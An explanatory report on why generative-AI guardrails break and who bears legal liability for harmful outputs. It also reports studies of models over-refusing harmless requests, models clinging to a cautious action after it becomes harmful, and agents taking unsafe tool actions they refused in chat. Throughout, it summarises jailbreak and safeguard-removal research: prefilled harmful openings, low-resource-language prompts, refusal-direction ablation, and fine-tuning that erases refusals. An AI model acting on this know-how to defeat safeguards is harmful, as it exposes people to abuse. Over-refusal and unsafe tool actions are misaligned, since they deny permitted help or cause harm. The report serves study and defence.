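# Guardrail Fragility and Legal Responsibility for Generative AI Outputs

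## What are guardrails, and who is involved when a model produces something harmful?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other media in response to a request. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on such models. A model that can draft a cover letter or retouch a photograph can also draft a threat, falsely accuse a real person of a crime, or put that person's face into a sexual image. Guardrails are measures meant to stop a model from producing or delivering harmful content like this. Some are part of how a company trains the model, some are separate programs that screen requests and outputs, and some are rules about who may use the service. All of them sometimes fail, and a person harmed as a result may have a claim against the company that trained the model, the company that built a product on it, the website where the output ended up,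 or the person who requested it.

### How a model produces text and pictures

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In training, a company runs huge amounts of existing text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. When a user sends a request (the prompt), the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the computation with the longer text until the answer is complete. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing for US lawmakers, points out. Nothing in this process checks whether a sentence is true or lawful,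 so a model can generate a false accusation against a real person in the same way it generates any other text.

Many image generators work by diffusion. The company adds random noise to captioned pictures and trains a network to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time over a few dozen steps, using a numerical encoding of the prompt to guide each step towards a picture that fits the words. The program can also start from a photograph. It either adds only some noise to the photograph or feeds it to the network alongside the prompt, so that the face and pose stay the same while the clothes or background change. Other generators are part of a chat model, like the one in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), which can take an image and transform it. Companies compete on how faithfully their generators do this. OpenAI's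 *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises more recognisable subjects when users supply reference photos. The accompanying safety document, *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, warns that the added realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing fakes of real people.

### One request on its way through a system

Suppose a small company offers a photo-editing app that runs on a larger company's model. A user uploads a picture of a colleague and asks the app to make the colleague appear naked, which is called nudification.

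A company can apply the first guardrail before it trains a model, by removing harmful material from the training data so that the model has less of it to learn from. *Preventing AI Misuse*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, gives the example of DALL-E 3, an older image generator, for which OpenAI removed sexual and violent content from the dataset. For its newer image models, OpenAI says only that classifiers, programs that sort content into categories, help "prevent or reduce" the use of such material, which is probably accurate.

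The next guardrail is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In its older form, the model either complies or refuses, depending on whether the prompt is acceptable. OpenAI called this approach brittle when users obscure their intent, and for GPT-5 it switched to training that focuses on whether the answer is safe. Such training can change a model's output before any filter runs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports tests using prompts that the company designed to elicit forbidden images. The ordinary mode produced 685 violating images out of 3,112 (22.0%). A "thinking" mode, which OpenAI had trained to turn such requests into acceptable ones, produced 464 out of 6,944 (6.7%).

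The app's owner can add instructions through a system prompt, a set of directions in ordinary language that the software loads before every conversation, usually out of the user's view. This app's prompt might tell the model never to undress anybody. Anthropic also changes such instructions mid-conversation. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that detect a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, after which the system adds instructions to steer the reply. But the model treats a system prompt as more text to continue from, so the prompt shifts the probabilities of the next tokens and does not guarantee any particular output.

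Google warns companies building on its models that harmful output can still occur despite safety tuning and a well-designed prompt, and suggests adding classifiers before and after the model. An input filter checks the request before the model acts on it. The filter is often a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or outputs as safe or unsafe. The app's owner does not have to build one. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free filter that takes text and images and returns an overall flag, a flag for each category of harm, and scores. It covers sexual content, violence and self-harm in both text and images, but harassment, hate and illicit advice only in text. An input filter may need to consider picture and words together, as in the example of the colleague's photograph, which is innocent on its own. OpenAI runs a combined check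 for malicious edits, and also compares uploads with digital fingerprints, called hashes, of known child sexual abuse material.

If the request gets through, an output filter examines the finished picture before the user sees it. With text, the filter may have to work while the model is still generating the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that watch the internal activity of the two larger models in that family. When the pattern suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen, runs a second check, and then either blocks the answer or lets it resume. How much the system relies on filters depends on the subject. In OpenAI's tests of the more precise version of Images 2.5, the system blocked 89.1% of hostile sexual prompts, and 10.4% ended in a harmless picture. For hateful prompts, the proportions were nearly reversed.

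Account monitoring can detect misuse that a single exchange does not reveal. When an account reaches set risk thresholds in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, OpenAI escalates it for further automated review and sometimes human review, and may then restrict or ban it. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and looks for misuse that shows up only in aggregate. Monitoring is harder for the photo app because its users reach the model through the app's account. OpenAI lets such apps attach an identifier to each end user's traffic so that it can act against one user without affecting the others, though the picture may already be on someone's phone by the time OpenAI acts.

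All this assumes that a company runs the model on its own servers. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. The model still has the effects of data filtering and refusal training when downloaded, but whoever runs it decides whether to add any filters.

### Counting the errors

A guardrail can let harmful content through or block something harmless, and the standard measures count these errors separately. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, put an input filter called Jev in front of a small language model and tested the setup with 720 harmful and 250 harmless prompts.

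| Outcome | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Filter blocked the prompt | 698 | 24 |
| Filter passed it, model refused | 5 | 3 |
| Model answered | 17 | 223 |
| Total | 720 | 250 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that a filter catches, here 698 of 720, or 96.9%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, here 24 of 250, or 9.6%. For the system as a whole, the attack success rate is the share of harmful attempts that get past the guardrails, here 17 of 720, or 2.4%. Over-refusal means declining or blocking a harmless request, which the system did for 27 of 250 prompts, or 10.8%.

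The filter made a large difference, since the model alone had answered 527 of the 720 harmful prompts. But neither of the last two rates would carry over directly to a public service. The harmful prompts were ordinary test questions rather than jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce content its guardrails should have stopped), and a determined attacker would probably do better than 2.4%. The harmless prompts came from a collection built to provoke needless refusals, such as a question about choking an opponent in judo, which the filter blocked. Ordinary users would probably see fewer such refusals. "Answered" is also a rough label, since one of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and judged six of them safe.

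Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tested a more lenient setup that immediately blocked only the highest-scoring prompts and checked the answers to doubtful ones. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 27 to 10, while answers to harmful prompts rose from 17 to 40. Judging a guardrail therefore requires both its attack success rate and its over-refusal rate.

The miss rate also depends on the denominator. OpenAI's filters caught 658 of the 685 violating pictures from the ordinary mode of Images 2.0 and missed 27, which is 3.9% of the violating pictures and 0.9% of everything the test generated. The test included no harmless prompts, so it gives no false positive rate. For the more precise version of Images 2.5, OpenAI reports that 1.09% of hostile prompts led to an unsafe picture that the checks would have missed. That rate does not apply to the more than 3 billion images people make each week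 with OpenAI's tools, because hostile test prompts are nothing like normal traffic.

### Who might have to answer for the picture

Suppose the guardrails failed to block the nudified picture and the user posted it on a social network. The user chose the photograph and wrote the request. The deployer, the company that offers the model in a product, ran the app, wrote its system prompt and chose whether to add filters. The developer, the company that trained the model, selected the data and carried out the refusal training. The hosting platform displayed the picture to everyone else. It is an intermediary, a service that carries or hosts content supplied by others.

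One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT, and a social network with its own image generator may hold every role except user. Platforms that host models can also be involved. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) discusses one such platform, Civitai, which uses an Amazon image-recognition service to scan the outputs of the models on its site.

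Developers try to settle some of the responsibility in advance. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance*, which covers child sexual abuse material, says that companies building on its models must ensure their users comply with the law. (It calls these companies "developers", though most are deployers in the sense used here.) Such terms can govern dealings between a developer and a deployer, but the colleague in the photograph has not agreed to them.

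The case against holding companies liable is strongest when a user sets out to defeat the guardrails. In Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), the legal scholar Jess Miers finds it hard to justify liability when a company had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately circumvented them. Liability would then depend largely on whether the safeguards were reasonable, and presumably on how hard the user had to try. The article also quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who suggests that the law could end up treating the model and the prompting user as "some kind of co-creators", a status without clear precedent.

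### Hosting a post and generating an answer

Social networks were moderating users' posts long before chatbots became popular, and the makers of generative models have borrowed their tools. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, most output filters are the same classifiers and hash-matching systems that platforms run on posts. But filtering a model's output is a different task from moderating posts. *Let Community Rules Be Reflected in Online Content Moderation* (2024) divides moderation of posts by whether it happens before publication, after publication, or after a user's report. *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021) observes that removal after posting is one of the main methods. In all three cases, a person has written the post before anyone judges it, so a moderator can examine the finished post, review it again, and restore it if the decision was wrong.

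An input filter runs before the model's output exists, so it can check only the request, and the same request may yield an acceptable answer one time and a harmful one the next. An output filter can check the answer, but only briefly, because AI services display content immediately. They therefore rely on automated moderation, and *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that no human moderator takes part at the moment of generation. Public reports help little, since only the user sees a private exchange, and someone who wanted a harmful picture is unlikely to report it. Hash matching finds copies of known files, so it misses newly generated pictures. However, unlike a social network, whose content comes from its users, an AI developer can retrain the source of the content.

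When the user posts the picture, the platform moderates it like any other post. Researchers have studied this stage less than the use of AI as a tool for moderators, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

The law has long held people liable for their own statements, but someone who only passes along another person's words is often less liable, liable only after learning what they contain, or not liable at all. In the United States, a 1996 statute known as Section 230 applies this distinction by keeping courts from treating online services as publishers of what others provide. Brannon and Holmes (2024), in *Section 230*, explain that the immunity covers those who provide access to content, not those who create it. The same company can do both, so its immunity depends on whether it developed the specific content at issue in the lawsuit.

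A chatbot's answer is much harder to fit into this scheme than a user's post, which the user wrote and the platform carried. The user asked for the chatbot's answer but did not write it, and the people whose writing went into the training data may never have written anything like it. The Congressional Research Service expects courts to look closely at how a given product generates its output and which part of that output the plaintiff calls illegal. Even if the output counts as the company's own speech, the plaintiff must still prove the underlying claim.

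## Why does refusal training break so easily?

An app without filters relies mostly on refusal training to decline harmful requests. Developers start from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and train it further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers. The result, usually called an aligned model, follows most instructions and declines some. Researchers have several overlapping explanations for why it declines so unreliably, and more than one may apply to the same failure.

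### Training for helpfulness competes with training for refusal

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces early jailbreaks to two weaknesses of safety training, which it calls competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. It argues that making models larger would not be enough to fix them.

A chat model's training objectives compete because they shape the same parameters. The model has learned to produce likely text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When these conflict, no fixed rule decides between them, so the answer depends on which training has the stronger effect on that prompt. A developer can add more refusal training, but the model will then probably refuse more harmless requests too, much as Cognetti and Krishnamachari's stricter filter did.

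Models from 2026 still show the conflict. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and Huang, 2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Some tasks looked risky but were permitted, and others looked routine but were not permitted. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the routine-looking actions it had no permission for, but completed only 28.7% of the risky-looking tasks it was allowed to do.

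Models can also favour helpfulness over refusal. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that both open-weight and proprietary models that handle images refused fewer harmful requests when they used tools. This seems to be partly because the models put reporting what a tool had found in the image ahead of deciding whether to refuse. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer partly restored refusals.

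### Refusal training covers fewer situations than the model's abilities do

Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model can handle a kind of request that its refusal training never included. This can happen because refusal training uses far fewer examples, covering a narrower range, than the texts a base model learns from.

Some of the clearest evidence that refusal training breaks easily comes from testing models in different languages. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes two early studies. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data, and the share that got past one widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that prompts in such languages were about three times as likely to produce harmful content as prompts in well-resourced languages,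 even when the user was not trying to bypass the safeguards.

Models still refuse harmful requests less often in low-resource languages than in English. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for four West African languages, reports refusal rates of about 90% in English and between 35% and 55% in the West African languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open-weight models from 2024 in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in well-resourced languages such as English and Chinese, 78.9% in a middle group, and 43.9% in the least-resourced group, which includes Swahili and Burmese.

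Aziz and colleagues also examined the models' activations, the lists of numbers each layer computes from the text. Using prompts in well-resourced languages, they subtracted the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. This gave them a direction, and they used a prompt's position along it as a harmfulness score. The same direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts well in the other languages, but the harmful prompts scored lower, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models refuse. In many of these failures, then, the activations contained information about the harm, but the model did not refuse.

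However, a model that fails to refuse does not always give a harmful answer. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compared four open-weight models in English and Somali. For three of them, most Somali outputs were incoherent, off-topic or otherwise impossible to classify.

Models that refuse a harmful request in chat may also still act on it when given tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, first as ordinary chat and then with tools such as one for making wire transfers. Of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe action once it had tools. Command R's figure is low because it rarely used tools. It used one on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those uses was unsafe. Safety reminders in the system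 prompt cut the rate from 37% to 11% in Llama 3.1 70B, but only from 25% to 23% in Mistral 7B. The tool versions of the requests also named specific tools, so the change in wording may account for some of the difference between chat and tool use.

### Refusal depends on the first few tokens

Another explanation is that refusal depends on a small part of what the model does. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that part at the beginning of the answer. They compared the base and aligned versions of two open-weight models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, on 330 harmful instructions. The aligned Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the aligned Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

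The researchers then measured how much alignment had changed the model at each position in an answer. They paired every instruction with a harmful answer from a jailbroken model. For each position k, they gave both versions the instruction and the answer's first k − 1 tokens, and compared the probabilities that the two versions assigned to the next token. The measure is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

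KL at position k = Σ P(v) × log( P(v) / Q(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. P(v) is the aligned model's probability that v comes next, and Q(v) is the base model's. If the two models assign the same probabilities, every logarithm is zero, and so is the divergence. Suppose there were only two possible tokens, "Sure" and "Sorry". If the base model gave "Sure" 90% and "Sorry" 10%, and the aligned model gave "Sure" 1% and "Sorry" 99%, the divergence would be about 2.2, using natural logarithms.

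In both pairs of models, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer has begun, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

The start of an answer matters because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If training pushes the probability of a harmful answer's first token close to zero, the whole answer becomes very unlikely, even if every later token is as likely as before. The model then does well in ordinary tests, but once a harmful answer has started, little in the model prevents the rest. When researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack succeeded against the aligned Llama 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens it succeeded 57.0% of the time. The base Llama, which had no refusal training,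 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test instructions, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot".

This explains several kinds of jailbreak. Some supply the start of a compliant answer or encourage the model to write one, and others sample many answers with unusual settings until one starts without a refusal.

Ordinary refusal training does little to change a model's behavior beyond the opening of an answer. People who write example answers do not start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. When training relies on ratings of the model's own answers, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes what would come next. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues mathematically that the training signal stays concentrated on early positions in the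 answer and leaves the model's behavior at later positions close to the base model's.

### Two repairs and their results

Qi and colleagues' first repair trains a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. They collected 256 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the model had to refuse immediately, and in the rest it had to switch to the refusal after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The researchers also added harmless instructions paired with the original model's answers, so that training would change the model's ordinary behaviour as little as possible.

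The second repair protects the opening tokens when somebody trains the model further. Ordinary training of this kind raises the probability of each token in the new examples. The repair multiplies the size of each token's adjustment by a weight:

w = 2σ( β × [log P(aligned) − log P(current)] )

Here P(aligned) is the probability that the original aligned model gives the token, P(current) is the probability under the model in training, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two probabilities are equal, so w is 1 and training proceeds normally. As the current model's probability rises above the original's, w falls towards 0 and the adjustments shrink. A larger β makes w fall sooner. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

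The table gives attack success rates for the aligned Llama-2-7B, measured on the 330 instructions.

| Repair | Test | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Recovery examples | Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Recovery examples | Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Recovery examples | Optimised text added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Recovery examples | Many sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
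| Protected opening | Further training on harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Protected opening | Further training on dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Protected opening | Further training on database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% |

The recovery examples reduced Llama's general quality only slightly. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The examples gave much less protection against further training on harmful examples, which still produced an attack success rate of 55.2%.

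With the opening protected, models trained on summaries or database queries performed almost as well as with ordinary training, but accuracy on maths problems was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. When the researchers applied the strong constraint to every token, the model stayed safe but maths accuracy fell to 2.1%, which supports their claim that the first tokens are the ones to protect. The constraint's benefit on harmless data is less clear, because the repair also included a gradual start to training, which alone brought the attack success rate on the dialogue summaries down to 3.8%. The gradual start alone did nothing against harmful examples. Qi and colleagues also warn that their methods may not withstand adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

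Researchers were still working on this weakness in 2026. *ShallowDefend* (2026), citing Qi and colleagues, describes alignment in current models as shallow. Its method trains a model to assess the request before answering, which spreads the effect of training over the assessment instead of concentrating it in a stock refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains in stages and measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much less likely each token of an unsafe answer becomes. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with staged training. The 3.3 suggests that standard training also affects tokens beyond the opening in these models, though much less strongly than staged training does.

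### Refusal also depends on a few directions inside the model

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) traced refusal to one direction in a model's activations, computed much as Aziz and colleagues later did. Removing this direction largely disabled refusal on a set of 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. If refusal depends on a single direction, a small change to the model can remove it while leaving the model's other abilities mostly intact.

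Later work has complicated the claim that there is only one refusal direction. Gupta and colleagues found that removing it reduced refusals in Command R and, to a lesser extent, in Mistral and Llama, but increased them in Qwen and Gemma. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identified distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, though strengthening any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, so a jailbreak can suppress refusal even when the model still represents the request as harmful. Refusal probably depends on more than one direction, but still only a small group.

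The concentration may also be partly due to stock openings. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a small open-weight model with about a billion parameters and linked the concentration to the repetitive openings of refusals in its training data. More varied openings made refusal harder to remove. This is a case study of one model, and larger ones may differ.

### Later training can weaken refusal, even when the data is harmless

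Companies often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Qi and colleagues found that refusal weakened within the first few steps of fine-tuning. After ten steps of training on dialogue summaries, the success rate of attacks on Llama had risen from 1.5% to 22.1%, and several hundred further steps added only a few percentage points. They hypothesize that this happens because aligned models learn to open helpful answers with stock phrases, while the new examples go straight to the answer. Fine-tuning would therefore make its largest corrections on the first few tokens, where they may also disrupt refusals.

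Newer models have the same problem. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two models on 100 ordinary instructions and answers. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5-7B. In a version of Llama trained on about 10,000 extra refusal examples, it rose from 0% to 59.6%. Llama's other abilities declined much less than its refusals, with its score on a general knowledge test falling from 68.6% to 55.0%. Choosing the training examples that conflicted least with refusal still left attack success rates above 50%.

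Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, ran a broader test on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least ten percentage points. To find out whether these models had lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations of each original model and applied it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions.

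At the end of the user's request, the classifier worked almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. But just before the answer began, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models with weakened refusal. The distinction between harmful and harmless requests survives, but it loses much of its influence somewhere between reading the request and starting the answer. That influence also seems easy to restore. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring the attack success rate back to 0% after training on 100 ordinary ones.

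The two teams disagree somewhat about where in the model the damage lies. Guo and colleagues place it in the last layers, because copying the final layer's activations from the original model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But those activations determine almost everything about the next token, so the test cannot show that the damage started there. Cao and colleagues could detect the damage by the halfway point of the layers in five of their eight models.

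The type of training data affects how much refusal weakens, but not reliably enough to give a rule. In Cao and colleagues' tests, general instructions and answers usually weakened refusal, while maths problems and medical questions mostly did not, although one model refused much less after training on maths problems. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses from the same maths dataset in Llama-3.1-8B, a model that had kept its refusals in Cao and colleagues' tests. Different training settings are the most likely reason. A company that fine-tunes a model would have to retest its refusals afterwards, whatever data it used.

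### A safe action can become harmful when the situation changes

Besides carrying out harmful requests, a model can fail by sticking to the cautious option after it has stopped being the safe one. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, call this brittle safety. In one of their scenarios, a process on a company's file server is writing more data than usual when a routine archiving job is due, so the right response is to log the activity and wait. Then a monitor shows the process overwriting thousands of files with scrambled content, as ransomware does. The right response is now to stop the process, because waiting would let the damage spread.

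The main test used 351 multiple-choice safety questions, each in two versions. The second version added a factual update that made the originally safe action harmful and a different action best. Choi and Kwon took the questions that a model had answered correctly in the first version and counted how often it chose the same action after the update. They did the same with everyday commonsense questions, where the update changed the right answer but did not involve safety.

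Across 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the models kept the outdated answer in 32.4% of the safety cases and 15.1% of the commonsense cases, a gap of 17.4 percentage points before rounding. Every model had a gap, ranging from 0.8 points in Qwen3-32B to 55.8 in Llama-3.1-8B. Good results on the original questions did not reliably indicate how a model would handle the update. On questions about dividing scarce resources, all 12 models scored above 90% in the first version, but their share of outdated answers after the update ranged from 13.7% to 90.0%.

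The safety questions might have been harder to revise. To check, Choi and Kwon wrote 73 pairs of safety and non-safety scenarios with the same format and similar length, and tested four models on them. The gap shrank to 11.9 points, and most of it came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-5.4 showed no statistically significant difference, and Qwen3-32B showed none. The effect is real but seems to depend heavily on the model.

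Misunderstanding the consequences explains only a minority of the failures. The researchers took 320 cases in which GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Llama-3.3-70B had stayed with the harmful action, and asked the same model what that action would lead to. The model predicted the harm correctly in 271 of them (84.7%). The researchers also examined written explanations from 11 models, and in 76% of the failures the model rejected some type of action whatever the circumstances.

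Some of this persistence may be reasonable distrust. In a test with seven models, describing the update as unverified raised the rate of outdated answers from 25.0% to 44.4%. In a set of 24 scenarios that included the file server, updates came as sensor or monitor readings, and the six models tested rarely made the mistake. Separate filters that saw only the proposed action caught none of the 24 harmful choices. Choi and Kwon did not compare models before and after refusal training, so their results do not show that this training is the cause. But the results fit the findings on languages and fine-tuning, in which a model acted against relevant information it had.

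### Why this matters more for open-weight models

A developer that runs its own model decides who can set the opening of an answer, change the sampling settings or fine-tune the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do all three. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that in 2023 Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still finds safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

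Researchers have tried to make refusals survive hostile fine-tuning, with limited success. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that fewer than 100 examples can reverse such techniques. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge resist only several hundred steps of hostile training. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) mentions cases in which ten unrelated examples were enough. The effects of filtering the original training data appear to last longer. The second of Qi and colleagues' repairs is of little use for downloadable models, because whoever downloads a model chooses how to train it.

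*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting open-weight models misses the real problem, since most commercial developers also let customers fine-tune their closed models, and researchers have weakened refusals that way too. The point about fine-tuning services is fair, but a company that runs one can screen the data, constrain the training, test the result and close the account. Screening will miss some of the data that weakens refusal because, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out, harmless examples can have this effect and do not look suspicious.

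Open-weight models also lose their refusals by accident. A small company might fine-tune one to answer questions about its products and never notice that the model now refuses far less, because the company tested only product knowledge. Guo and colleagues' ten safety examples suggest a simple fix for a careful deployer. But someone who removed the refusals on purpose has no reason to apply it, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

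## Why do separate safety filters miss harmful content, and could any filter be perfect?

A separate filter does not depend on the model's refusal training, so it can still work after a jailbreak or careless fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals. But most filters that judge meaning are also trained language models, and they make errors too.

### How a guard model reaches a verdict

Companies usually build a guard model by fine-tuning an existing language model on prompts and answers labelled safe or unsafe. The guard produces a label instead of a reply, and its score for the token "unsafe" minus its score for "safe" measures the strength of the signal to block the text.

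By default, the guard blocks when this difference is above zero, but a deployer with access to the scores can set a different threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful texts but also blocks more harmless ones, and a higher threshold does the opposite. Reducing both errors at once requires a guard whose scores better separate harmful from harmless texts.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, unsafe or "controversial". According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), its strict mode treats controversial texts as unsafe and its loose mode treats them as safe. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) ran both modes of one version of the model on texts of about 256 words. The strict mode caught 87.9% of the harmful texts and wrongly flagged about 15% of the harmless ones. The loose mode caught only 56.5% but wrongly flagged under 4%. In Alibaba's own tests, each mode did better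 on some test sets, and the reported average uses the better mode for each set. That average overstates the performance a deployer can expect, since a deployer has to choose a mode without knowing what users will send.

Filtering also takes time, so *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) counts delay, along with wrongly blocked content, among a guardrail's drawbacks for users.

A threshold that works for one kind of content may work badly for another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Meta's Llama Guard 3 at its built-in setting. The filter flagged 85% of a curated set of violations, but only 54% of malicious instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads. The false positive rate was about the same in both tests, at 9% and 10%.

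Resetting the threshold only partly helps. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) adjusted several guards for instructions to robots, using 71 harmless instructions as a reference. Even with the threshold set to flag seven of those, the guards missed between 13% and 62% of instructions whose harm was implied rather than stated. They also flagged up to 13 of 51 harmless instructions in a comparison set. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude from 32,460 human-labelled samples in 15 categories of harm that different threats need different boundaries between safe and unsafe, and that a single guard model has trouble learning them all.

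### Ten guard models on public and unseen prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (November 2025), Young tested ten downloadable guard models on 1,445 English prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from published collections, 800 harmful and 500 harmless. The other 145 were new, and guards were supposed to block 135 of them. Many of the new prompts presented a request as business, research or customer service instead of stating a harmful aim.

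Accuracy is the share of all prompts, harmful and harmless, that a guard labelled correctly. The table shows six of the nine models for which Young compares public and unseen prompts.

| Guard model | Harmful prompts caught, all sources | Harmless prompts passed, all sources | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, unseen prompts | Gap in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 82.0% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
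| WildGuard-7B | 78.0% | 91.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 77.1% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 21.8% | 97.3% | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 57.6% | 64.1% | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 49.9% | 65.7% | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

Qwen3Guard had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but also the largest gap between public and unseen prompts. The gaps are not all comparable, because 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 7% of the unseen ones. A guard that passes almost everything is therefore more accurate on the public set. If LlamaGuard-3-8B had caught the same share of harmful prompts and passed the same share of harmless ones in both sets, its accuracy would still have been about 51% on the public prompts and 27% on the unseen ones. These figures are close to its actual results, so its gap mostly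 reflects the mix of prompts.

The same calculation gives Qwen3Guard about 83% on the unseen prompts, but it scored 33.8%. The published figures imply that it caught roughly 90% of the harmful public prompts and about a third of the harmful unseen ones.

Young suggests that guards may have seen the public prompts in training, but says the test cannot prove it. The guards may instead have learned the style of public test prompts too closely, or the new prompts may be of a different and harder kind. The new prompts differed from the public ones in both origin and style, so the results cannot separate memorisation from difficulty. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are one attempt to train filters on a wider range of requests.

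Some of the labels are also debatable. The social-engineering prompts include a customer's plea for a refund outside the returns period, which a shop might want its chatbot to decline but a general safety filter has little reason to block. Young also wrote the new prompts in styles likely to succeed, and with only 145 prompts, the margin of error is 8.2 percentage points. The evidence that Qwen3Guard does worse on new prompts is convincing, but the exact size of the drop would probably differ with another set.

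Young recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalise, and suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may suit a service that expects new attacks. It beat Qwen3Guard on the unseen prompts, but it caught only half of the harmful prompts overall and wrongly blocked about a third of the harmless ones, which few public services could accept.

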